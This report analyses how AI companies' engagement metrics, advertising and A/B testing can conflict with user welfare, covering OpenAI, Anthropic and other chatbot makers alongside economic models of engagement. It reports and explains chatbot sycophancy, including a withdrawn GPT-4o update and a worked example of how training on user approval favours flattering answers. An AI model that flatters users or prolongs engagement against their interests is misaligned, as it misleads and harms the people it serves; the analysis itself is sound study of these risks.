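# Conflicts between following the evidence and business metrics at AI companies

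## What AI companies promise about evidence, and what their metrics count

An AI company can find that the version of its chatbot people return to most often also harms some of them. It then has to decide whether to base the release on return use or on the harm. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a slight change in its tone reaches more people than live in any country except India and China.

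When an AI company changes a chatbot, it gets usage figures automatically and continuously. It learns more slowly how the change affects people, from safety tests, outside researchers, complaints, and employees who try a new version and dislike something they cannot quite name. Both kinds of information are evidence, and a well-run experiment on usage is usually stronger evidence than an employee's hunch. But the experiment measures only whether people use and like the product, which they may do even if it is bad for them.

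Some companies have promised to give weight to findings about users' welfare even when usage figures point the other way. This report uses "follow the evidence" as a label for these promises, but it is not any company's official phrase. The closest wording is OpenAI's "We start with the facts", which opens a list of principles for handling lawsuits over users' mental health, not for designing ChatGPT.

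### What the metrics count

Daily active users, the number of different people who use a product on a given day, is the main measure of a product's size. Product teams use it to track growth, and executives set targets for it. OpenAI usually publishes weekly figures, which are a looser count because one visit in seven days is enough. In *AI's metrics question*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans called weekly active users "a pretty weak metric", arguing that a tool someone opens once a week is not changing that person's life.

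Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. If 1,000 people open a chatbot on a Monday and 400 of them open it again the following Monday, one-week retention is 40%. A burst of news coverage can raise the number of daily users for a while, but it does little for retention unless the newcomers stay, so product teams tend to treat retention as the better sign that they have made something people want. Retention doesn't measure why people come back, so a programmer with a new bug every morning and a lonely person who cannot stop talking to the chatbot count the same.

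Both figures are measures of engagement, meaning how often, how long and how intensely people use a product. After a hearing on chatbots, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published written answers to senators that list sessions per user among the standard product metrics and refer to Google's HEART framework, which stands for happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success. Of these, only happiness and task success come close to measuring whether the user got anything out of the visit.

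Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record whether a user liked a particular answer. A team can use the clicks to compare two versions of a model. It can also use them in training as a reward signal, a score that makes the model more likely to produce highly rated responses. OpenAI has done both. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but also that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Favoring such responses contributes to sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

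In an A/B test, the company gives random groups of users different versions of the product and compares the groups on these measures. According to the same post, OpenAI first puts a new model through safety checks and other evaluations. It then gives the model to a small number of users, and staff look at thumbs ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and usage patterns. If 42% of a large group on the new version come back the next week, compared with 40% of a large group on the old one, the new version very probably caused the difference, because users were assigned to the groups at random.

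The test cannot measure anything the team did not think to record. It can also miss slow effects, since a two-week trial will not detect a dependence that takes three months to form. Companies can partly fix this with a holdout group, users they deliberately keep on the old version to measure the effect of a change over a longer period. They still have to decide to measure dependence as well as visits.

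### How return rates came to matter at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, and for years its staff judged their work by whether a demonstration, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, arrived in the summer of 2022 from a career in consumer products. He described the shift to counting visitors in an interview for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former employees.

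Turley said OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought the company. "This was controversial at the time," he said, recalling that colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. The product team thought it mattered a good deal, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for judging new versions of the chatbot.

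The researchers' puzzlement had some basis, even though a company that sells subscriptions needs to know whether anyone uses the product. Before 2023, a finding that a model behaved badly competed with other researchers' opinions, but afterwards it competed with a usage figure that changed every hour.

### When a promise binds

Any company can say that it cares about its users. To judge whether it would still act on that when retention is high, one can ask what finding would require it to act, who decides whether that finding has occurred, and what happens if the company breaks its word.

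A bank loan is a simple example of a promise with a trigger, a judge and a penalty. The borrower promises to keep its debts below a stated multiple of its earnings. The lender reads the accounts and decides whether the borrower has broken the promise, and if so it can demand its money back. A promise is binding in this sense when someone other than the managers who made it can enforce it by imposing a real penalty on the company. Without a trigger, managers can always say they need more evidence. If they are also the judges, the people responsible for growth decide whether the company must accept less of it. If there is no penalty, they will probably break the promise in the first bad quarter.

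A promise that fails this test may still be sincere, and it may do some good. Employees can quote it in an argument, and journalists can compare it with what the company later did.

### OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT

OpenAI made its most direct promise on May 2, 2025, days after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. "We commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals," the company wrote, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." A qualitative signal might be an experienced tester's report that a model feels wrong.

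This changed OpenAI's stated policy. Its launch-blocking tests, which stop a release if a model fails them, had mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users. It had used its tests for misbehavior such as hallucination (inventing facts) and deception more to track progress. It now said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping a launch.

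However, OpenAI named the kinds of problem that would trigger the commitment but not how strong the signal must be, so it is unclear whether one uneasy tester is enough or a whole team must object. The heading above the commitment refers to "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", which means a signal can be outweighed. OpenAI also promised explicit approval of a model's behavior before each launch, but it didn't say who would give that approval and set no penalty for breaking the promise. Leaving the threshold open is reasonable, because a fixed one catches only what somebody thought to measure and OpenAI wanted to catch other problems too, but this doesn't justify failing to say who gives the approval.

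Three months later, on August 4, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", on the grounds that returning shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The post closes with a single test: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?"

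The August promise is much weaker than the one in May. It contains no finding that would oblige OpenAI to act, and the "we" who must feel reassured is the company. But it does show which measures OpenAI plays down and which one it keeps. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley sent employees a message that linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The August wording doesn't rule out such a target, and the two are consistent if one accepts that people come back because the product helps them.

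### Anthropic's statements on wellbeing

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, questions whether engagement is a good measure of helpfulness. In *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 post explaining why Claude carries no advertising, the company wrote that the time people spend and how often they return "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful". It suggested that the most useful conversation might be a short one that needs no follow-up. Anthropic promises to be transparent about its reasons if it ever revisits the decision on advertising, but this leaves it free to change course. Because its income comes from business contracts and subscriptions, it would probably lose less revenue by playing down engagement than a company that depends on consumer attention, although it still needs subscribers to keep coming back.

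The fullest statement of the same idea is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's character. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should not foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this is not in the person's genuine interest. Claude should be engaging only as a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not out of compulsion. These instructions cover how the model should behave in a conversation. They set no rule for what Anthropic must do if it discovers that a finished model behaves otherwise, beyond a general commitment to be open about the gap.

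Elsewhere in the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith argue that firm rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, but make violations easier to spot and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. They think rules make most sense when errors are serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives that others could exploit. Their reasoning is about an AI model, but it seems to apply at least as well to managers who must decide on a launch while usage is rising. For those decisions Anthropic, like OpenAI, has mostly chosen judgment over firm rules.

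Anthropic's most checkable promise, made in a December 18, 2025 post on user wellbeing, is to publish its methods and results on suicide-related conversations and sycophancy. The post included some unflattering results. In one test, staff took real conversations in which older Claude models may have been sycophantic and had newer models take over partway through. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's latest large model, corrected course 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

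Anthropic attributed the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, and that explanation matters more than the scores. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. The decision may well have been right, since on a separate test using long simulated conversations, all three models scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than their predecessor, Opus 4.1. But it shows that a promise to publish does little to constrain a release, because Anthropic could keep that promise in full and still settle the trade-off however it liked.

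In 2026, Anthropic announced a $5 million program to fund outside researchers who build tests of how AI affects wellbeing. The grantees work independently and publish openly, which eases the concern about who produces the evidence, but Anthropic did not commit to act on what they find. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance stockholders' returns against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty does not specify what findings would settle a dispute.

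### Google, Meta, Character.AI and xAI

The other large chatbot makers have announced protections, mostly for minors, without any general promise about evidence. Google's nearest equivalent is *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). It describes safeguards that keep Gemini, Google's chatbot, from acting as a companion to young users or using language that simulates intimacy, and training that discourages Gemini from reinforcing anyone's false beliefs. It does not discuss usage metrics or when Google would hold back a release.

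Meta appears to have made no promise to put findings about users ahead of engagement. In *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, Ortutay (2025) reported that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' one-on-one chats with Meta's AI characters, but that the main assistant would stay on. Meta later suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether. The suspension had some commercial cost, since Social Media Today observed that Meta had been adding such characters to its apps to boost engagement.

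Fortune (2025) reported in October that Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personas, would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. In an interview carried by the Deccan Herald, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said of the effects of long open-ended chats, "We don't know whether they're good or bad." The company had apparently made no standing promise about evidence, yet it withdrew a central feature from minors while the evidence was unclear. Lawsuits were mounting at the time, so it is hard to say how much the research influenced the decision, and nothing commits Character.AI to decide the same way again.

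xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, does not appear to have made an equivalent promise about the chatbot. The closest is Musk's promise about the social network X, formerly Twitter, which xAI acquired, as Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) noted. *Elon Musk promised to “optimize unregretted user-minutes” on Twitter*, by Media Matters, a campaign group critical of Musk, records his pledge that the network would maximize "unregretted user-minutes". To measure those, the company would have to find out how people feel afterwards about the time they spent. In January 2024, according to Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*, Musk instead boasted of total seconds, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion worldwide, or about 100 million hours, which includes time users regretted.

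### The Sora promise

OpenAI made the most explicit promise when it launched Sora, a video app, at the end of September 2025. It blamed many of the problems with other apps on business models that reward decisions "at odds with user wellbeing". In *Sora 2*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set the test that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better for using the app than they would have been without it. If not, OpenAI would make "significant changes", and if those failed it would "discontinue offering the service".

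Unusually, Altman named both a trigger and a severe consequence. He also mentioned periodic checks on users' mood and wellbeing, which could have supplied the data. The threshold is lenient, since an app that left 49% of its users worse off would pass. The larger gap is that he named nobody outside OpenAI to run the survey, see the answers or decide that a problem was beyond fixing.

On March 24, 2026, about six months after the first users joined Sora, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to the company wanting to narrow its focus and save staff and computing power, of which Sora was using a good deal. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) relayed a report that Altman told employees the closure would free resources for the next generation of models. Neither explanation was based on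 whether most users felt better off.

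## When growth targets and users' welfare diverge

When someone who has tried a chatbot comes back to it, that is some evidence that it helps them, because they know roughly what it does and could have spent the time on something else. Economists call inferring what people want from what they choose "revealed preference". OpenAI makes this inference when it treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The inference is sound for much of what people do with chatbots. For example, someone whose spreadsheet formula fails finds out within a minute and can easily try a rival product.

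Return visits are weaker evidence that an app helps people when they open it out of habit, cannot tell what it is doing to them, or have nowhere else to take the problem. Return visits also don't measure the effects on anyone else, such as a partner whom the chatbot has helped the user to blame for every quarrel. Even without these problems, a return visit shows only that the product is better than the alternative. If a new version is much worse for people than the old one but still slightly better than nothing, most will keep coming back.

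### Users who stay longer than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips or may hope someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behavior rather than from greed.

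Kleinberg and his co-authors model a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side and consumes a stream of items such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability *p*, and if it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. They call *p* the content's "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes you want another bite. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side until that side has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. The user also gives up *W* per item, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones.

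A session then has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net worth of *v* − *W*. The unwanted part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and during it the user gets nothing and loses *W* each time. Adding the parts together gives:

- Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

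Raising either *q* or *p* makes sessions longer, the first by adding items the user wants and the second by adding items the user doesn't want. A company that records only session length cannot tell which it has raised.

Invented numbers for a chatbot show how large the gap can be. Suppose the first message answers the user's question and adds 1 to their welfare, each later message lowers their welfare by 0.2 through lost time or sleep, and the user continues after each message with probability *p*. (This is the same model with *q* = 0, *v* = 1.2 and *W* = 0.2.) The expected length of the conversation is 1/(1 − *p*) messages. All but one are later messages, so expected welfare is 1 − 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

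| Probability of continuing | Expected messages | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.8 |

Suppose a redesign ends every answer with a tempting question and raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9. An A/B test would show conversations five times as long, but the average user would go from gaining 0.8 to losing 0.8.

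That last result requires a user who doesn't foresee how long they will stay. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective side decides whether to open the app at all, and it correctly predicts how long the impulsive side will keep it there. Such a user would stay away once *p* passed five in six, so if a company kept raising *p*, conversations would grow to six messages and then usage would drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's welfare is zero. This may be why some of a platform's heaviest users abruptly delete their accounts. A user who underestimates the pull would keep using the app past that point and be worse off.

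This is partly good news for companies that track retention instead of session length. If the decision to return is reflective, it contains information about welfare that a long session does not. But retention gives a late warning, since in the table a user at 0.2 returns just as a user at 0.8 does, even though the product is worth only a quarter as much to the first user. The decision to open an app can also be impulsive, and the model leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what a person wants later.

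If making a product more gripping also makes it more enjoyable, engagement and welfare may rise together for a while. Suppose users want four items on average, each worth three times the alternative, and that each item's value rises a little as *p* rises (*q* = 0.75, *W* = 1, *v* = 3 + *p*). With these numbers, the formulas show welfare rising from 8 to 9 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5 and sessions lengthen from four items to five. Welfare then falls, reaching zero at a *p* of about 0.92, when sessions last nearly 16 items. A team that saw only the early results would be right that engagement was tracking welfare, but badly wrong to expect that to continue.

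Engagement metrics can also mislead when use isn't compulsive. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that takes five exchanges to give an answer it could have given in one also raises engagement, because the user wants to continue, but only because they don't have the answer yet.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company find out which situation it is in by surveying users after a session and comparing their satisfaction with how long they stayed. If impulse tends to outlast interest, satisfaction will eventually fall as sessions get longer. The company could also ask how long people had meant to stay. Surveys produce far less data than usage logs, so the company would use them to decide how far to trust the logs, not to replace them. This seems quite practical for a company with hundreds of millions of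 users. But the model fits chatbots imperfectly, because it assumes that items do not adapt to the user, and a chatbot adapts each reply to what the user has just written.

### Why a usage target draws effort away from harm

The platform in that model misreads its users, but everyone who works there wants the same thing. A real company also has to direct its staff, partly by setting targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employee has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such plans expect teachers to work harder on the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

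In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest formal case, a contractor remodeling a house divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things the homeowner can't measure, like courtesy and attention to detail. Each hour goes to one or the other, and both are equally tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus because they don't mind it.

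With fixed pay, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, only fast work earns extra, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. If a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner has paid extra to get nothing. The best bonus for speed is therefore zero, even if the homeowner can measure speed perfectly.

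A chatbot company can measure daily use far more easily than users' growing emotional reliance. If it gives a product team a target for daily users, the team will tend to spend its time on changes that raise that number, even if all its members care about reliance. Even without a bonus tied to the target, promotions and the attention of senior executives probably have much the same effect.

The extreme result, that the measured task should earn no reward at all, depends on the neglected task being essential and on attention moving freely between the two. In less extreme cases, the best reward is weaker but not zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a stronger reward for the measured one makes sense. Fixing a bug that makes ChatGPT lose people's work should increase both usage and welfare, so rewarding the fix isn't a concern. The problem arises with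 changes to a chatbot's warmth or persistence, which can increase usage without improving welfare.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show three ways an employer can respond. It can measure the neglected task better. They think commercial building contracts often include penalties for delay, while home remodeling contracts rarely do, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. The employer can also restrict what employees may do. Or it can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and pay only the first by results. An AI company could likewise set usage targets for its growth team and none for the people who assess harm. But a single change to a model's tone affects both usage and reliance, so someone still has to choose between increasing usage and limiting reliance.

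### What different sources of revenue reward

These models explain how a company could harm users while meaning well. Its source of revenue affects how much it gains from harming them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better for the person. Every way of selling a chatbot creates this incentive, but to different degrees.

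Advertising most affects the economics of serving free users. Without ads, each message from a free user costs the company money for computing and brings in no revenue, which is one reason companies limit free use. With ads, each message can earn something. If advertisers pay each time someone sees an ad, revenue rises with the number of messages. If they pay only for clicks or purchases, a long conversation about loneliness may earn nothing, while a short one about tents may earn a good deal. Paying for clicks or purchases therefore weakens the incentive to prolong conversations without reducing the incentive to make the chatbot a daily habit, because a person who consults it about everything is more likely to be using it when they want to buy a tent.

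A subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month brings in the same revenue however much they use the product. Heavy use costs more to serve, so in any given month the company would make more money if they used it less. But it also needs them to feel they got their money's worth when the subscription comes up for renewal. Subscriptions therefore reward retention more than long sessions, which is better for users. However, a renewal, like a return visit, doesn't show why the person stayed. Plans that charge more for higher usage limits also bring back some of the incentive to increase use.

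Companion apps have the sharpest conflict because they sell conversation. A user of a general chatbot can finish a task and leave, but someone who wants company has no obvious stopping point. Whether the app charges a fee or shows ads, its most attached users are likely to bring in the most revenue. Some of them may be getting real comfort, so it is hard to tell from usage alone when attachment has become harmful. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while facing lawsuits, which shows that a company in this business can act against the incentive, at least under legal pressure.

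The conflict is probably weakest when AI companies sell to businesses. A company that buys an AI system to answer customers' emails can count the emails, check the answers and change supplier. It has little interest in whether its employees enjoy chatting with the system. But the buyer is not always the person affected. An employer may not care much if a tool wears its staff out, and a business that buys access to a model may use it to run a companion app and so face the same conflict itself. A supplier that charges by the amount of text a model handles also earns more from a system that takes ten steps than from one that takes two.

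Anderson and colleagues propose that companies train and evaluate at least one mode for long-term well-being and let anyone choose it. In the model above, this would let a user's reflective side choose in advance. It is a good idea for people who know they have a problem, but it would do much less for those who don't, and it wouldn't change how the company makes money.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

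OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Altman had once described advertising as a "last resort". According to Storyboard18, a marketing news site, he now cited the immense cost of running AI systems and people who would rather not pay. Ads would appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on the more expensive plans.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. It tied advertising to OpenAI's mission of making AI widely available. Ads would be separate from ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them. Advertisers would not see conversations. Users could turn off personalization and would always have a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan. In the last principle, which bears most directly on engagement, OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in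 ChatGPT," and promised to put user trust and experience before revenue.

This pledge covers time spent but not how often people return, which OpenAI said in 2025 that it tracks. Advertising rewards frequent use at least as much as long use, so the pledge leaves OpenAI free to pursue a target at least as important as the one it rules out. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the start of the US test on February 9, restated the five principles, but its passage on long-term value focused on how relevant and useful ads could be and omitted the sentence about time spent. OpenAI still says that its principles guide the business, so it has not withdrawn the pledge, but it has given the pledge little prominence.

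The test started with logged-in adults. OpenAI chose ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. It said it would not show ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or to anyone who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

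OpenAI has since loosened several of the initial limits. In May, Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* noted that advertisers in the US could also reach logged-out users, whose age OpenAI presumably has less information to estimate. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced that the company was testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. In October, OpenAI announced picture ads that would appear while ChatGPT generates an image. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

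The limit on sensitive topics is harder to assess. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of the October announcement, describes safeguards that help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts". It also reports a finding that WeightWatchers spent 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than it usually does through search ads. That doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule, because a weight-loss company can advertise beside a conversation about recipes. But a person who asks for low-calorie recipes every night may have an eating disorder, and a check on the conversation's topic might not catch this.

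Users can't easily check the promise about answers either. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that without access to OpenAI's training data and methods, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has subtly tilted responses toward one product. This argument is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

OpenAI's ad revenue has grown quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot* relayed a Reuters report that annualized ad revenue passed $100 million within six weeks of launch. By the end of August the figure was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In December, EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer had put it at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales,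 up from $2 billion before the holiday period. These figures scale recent income up to a full year, so a shopping peak inflates them. Even the highest is less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI has projected for 2026. Advertising therefore does not yet dominate OpenAI's incentives, but at this rate of growth it could become a large part of them fairly soon.

### Hitzig's resignation and Anthropic's refusal

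Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in a New York Times essay that week. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the advertising business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules.

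Hitzig rejected the idea that the only choice is between ads and an expensive product for the rich, and proposed three alternatives. The first was a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI to do valuable work at scale pay a surcharge that funds free or cheap access for everyone else. The second was to accept ads but put the use of personal data under independent oversight with binding power. The third was to give control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

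The cross-subsidy deals most directly with the incentive, because it would remove the need to earn money from free users' attention. It would also be the hardest for one company to adopt alone, since business customers could move to a rival that didn't charge the extra. Independent oversight of data would leave the incentive in place but could stop some of the worst ways of acting on it. Neither oversight nor a data trust would necessarily prevent a company from making its chatbot more habit-forming, which doesn't require personal data.

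OpenAI's published accounts of its ads business through October 2026 describe no arrangements like these. The company also earns money from subscribers and businesses, which gives it some of the benefit of a cross-subsidy without any commitment to keep it. The outside checks it announced in October are for advertisers. It is developing trials with DoubleVerify and IAS, which assess whether ads appear in settings that suit a brand. A brand's wish to avoid distressing conversations may incidentally protect some users, but neither company's role is to represent users.

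Anthropic published its case against advertising a few days before the ChatGPT test began. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also consider whether the conversation is an opportunity to sell something. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase engagement. It conceded that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but said that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company introduces them.

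OpenAI's actions since February partly fit that prediction. It has added ad formats, countries and ways of targeting users, but it has also kept the more expensive plans free of ads and continued to promise that ads do not affect answers. OpenAI's strongest argument is that ads help pay for a free service that more than a billion people use each week, many of whom could not afford a subscription. If those people would otherwise have a much worse chatbot or none, some distortion of incentives may be acceptable. Anthropic gives up relatively little by refusing ads, and it has a commercial interest in making them look bad.

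### Whether harmed users leave

Companies can reasonably reply that a product helps nobody if nobody returns to it, so ignoring retention would mean ignoring useful evidence. Subscribers can also cancel a product that harms them, and a reputation for harming people would be expensive, particularly with business customers. On this view, growth and welfare may diverge for a month or two but not for long.

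Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version of this reply. If no content strongly tempts users to keep consuming more, and all of it is about equally valuable, then maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result they could have. A coding assistant may come close to meeting these conditions, so a target for its number of daily users seems fairly harmless. A chatbot that people also confide in probably doesn't come close to meeting them.

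The claim that harmed users leave is the weakest part of the reply. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support, through interviews, diaries and group discussions over six months. Participants worried about dependence, one-sided validation and privacy, but many continued anyway. Some did not notice they were starting to rely on the chatbot until a conversation upset them. One had stopped going to therapy because of the cost, and another could not afford even a reduced rate. When people in this position return, it mainly shows how poor their alternatives are. They may still be right to return, since imperfect support can be better than none, and participants described real benefits.

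The study can't show how common this is. It recruited people who already used a chatbot for support at least once a week, so it would have missed anyone who had tried one, disliked the effect and quit. Some participants also set limits or stopped. But 18 people are enough to show that someone can keep using a chatbot that harms them, and can know about a risk without acting on it.

Trust has commercial value, and OpenAI appears to take it seriously. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days in 2025, and in March 2026 it cited no effect on "consumer trust metrics" as a reason to expand its ads test. But a company's concern for trust protects users only from harms they can see and trace to the product. Flattery is a difficult case because flattered users may well trust the chatbot more.

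Subscriptions don't remove the pressure for growth either. In October 2025, when OpenAI set its "Code Orange" goal of 5% more daily users, ChatGPT carried no ads and its revenue from individual users came mainly from subscriptions. The company may already have been preparing for advertising, and more free users also means more potential subscribers. Either way, a ban on ads would not have prevented the target. The source of revenue matters, but a company competing for users, or needing investors to believe it will keep growing, has reasons to raise usage under any of these revenue models.

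Selling shares to the public is likely to add to those reasons. Delo.ua's *Реклама в ChatGPT приносить $1 млрд на рік*, a Ukrainian news report on the growth of ChatGPT's ads, said in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing, and Anthropic has filed its own registration statement. Listed companies report revenue every quarter, and investors in consumer technology usually look closely at user numbers as well. A listing helps users in some ways, because companies must tell investors about serious risks and can be sued for misleading them. But a slow increase in emotional reliance would not appear in the accounts until it led to lawsuits or cancellations. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to executives as much as to their staff, and OpenAI's public reporting on its ads is already more specific about revenue than about trust. It published revenue figures in March,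 August and December 2026, but its March and August updates gave no numbers on trust, only assurances that ads had caused no harm and that its measures "remained strong".

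## How user approval becomes a training target

A company's target for daily users affects what its chatbot writes only if something connects the two. Product staff partly connect them when they choose the version of the chatbot that more people come back to. Training can connect them more directly, because a company can turn users' reactions into a score and adjust the model until its answers score higher. The model can end up flattering users even if nobody at the company intended it.

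### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI described its training process in the May 2025 post on sycophancy. It takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates each response using a set of reward signals and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

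User feedback covers answers that an existing model gave, but training produces new answers that no user has seen. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The chatbot then learns from this predicted approval, including any mistakes in the predictions.

With several signals, the total reward for an answer *y* is a weighted sum:

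*R*(*y*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*y*)

Each *s* is the score from one signal and each *w* is the weight the company gives it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to send their sister a furious email. A candid answer says the email was unfair and suggests an apology. A flattering answer says the sister deserved it. To keep the sum short, let "quality" stand for every signal except approval. In this invented example, the candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, then *R* = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

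| Weight on approval | Reward, candid | Reward, flattering | Chance of the flattering answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 17% |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 96% |

The last column assumes that the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. It also assumes that training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting behavior, as is common. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of one answer against the other are the starting odds multiplied by *e*^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference in reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, here 0.05.

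The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once approval has more than a third of the weight. In general, this happens when *w*/(1 − *w*) exceeds the gap in quality divided by the gap in approval, which here is 0.2/0.4. An approval term therefore does the most damage where two answers differ little in measured quality but a lot in how much people like them. Personal advice fits that description much better than spreadsheet formulas, where a wrong answer scores far lower on quality and the user usually finds out.

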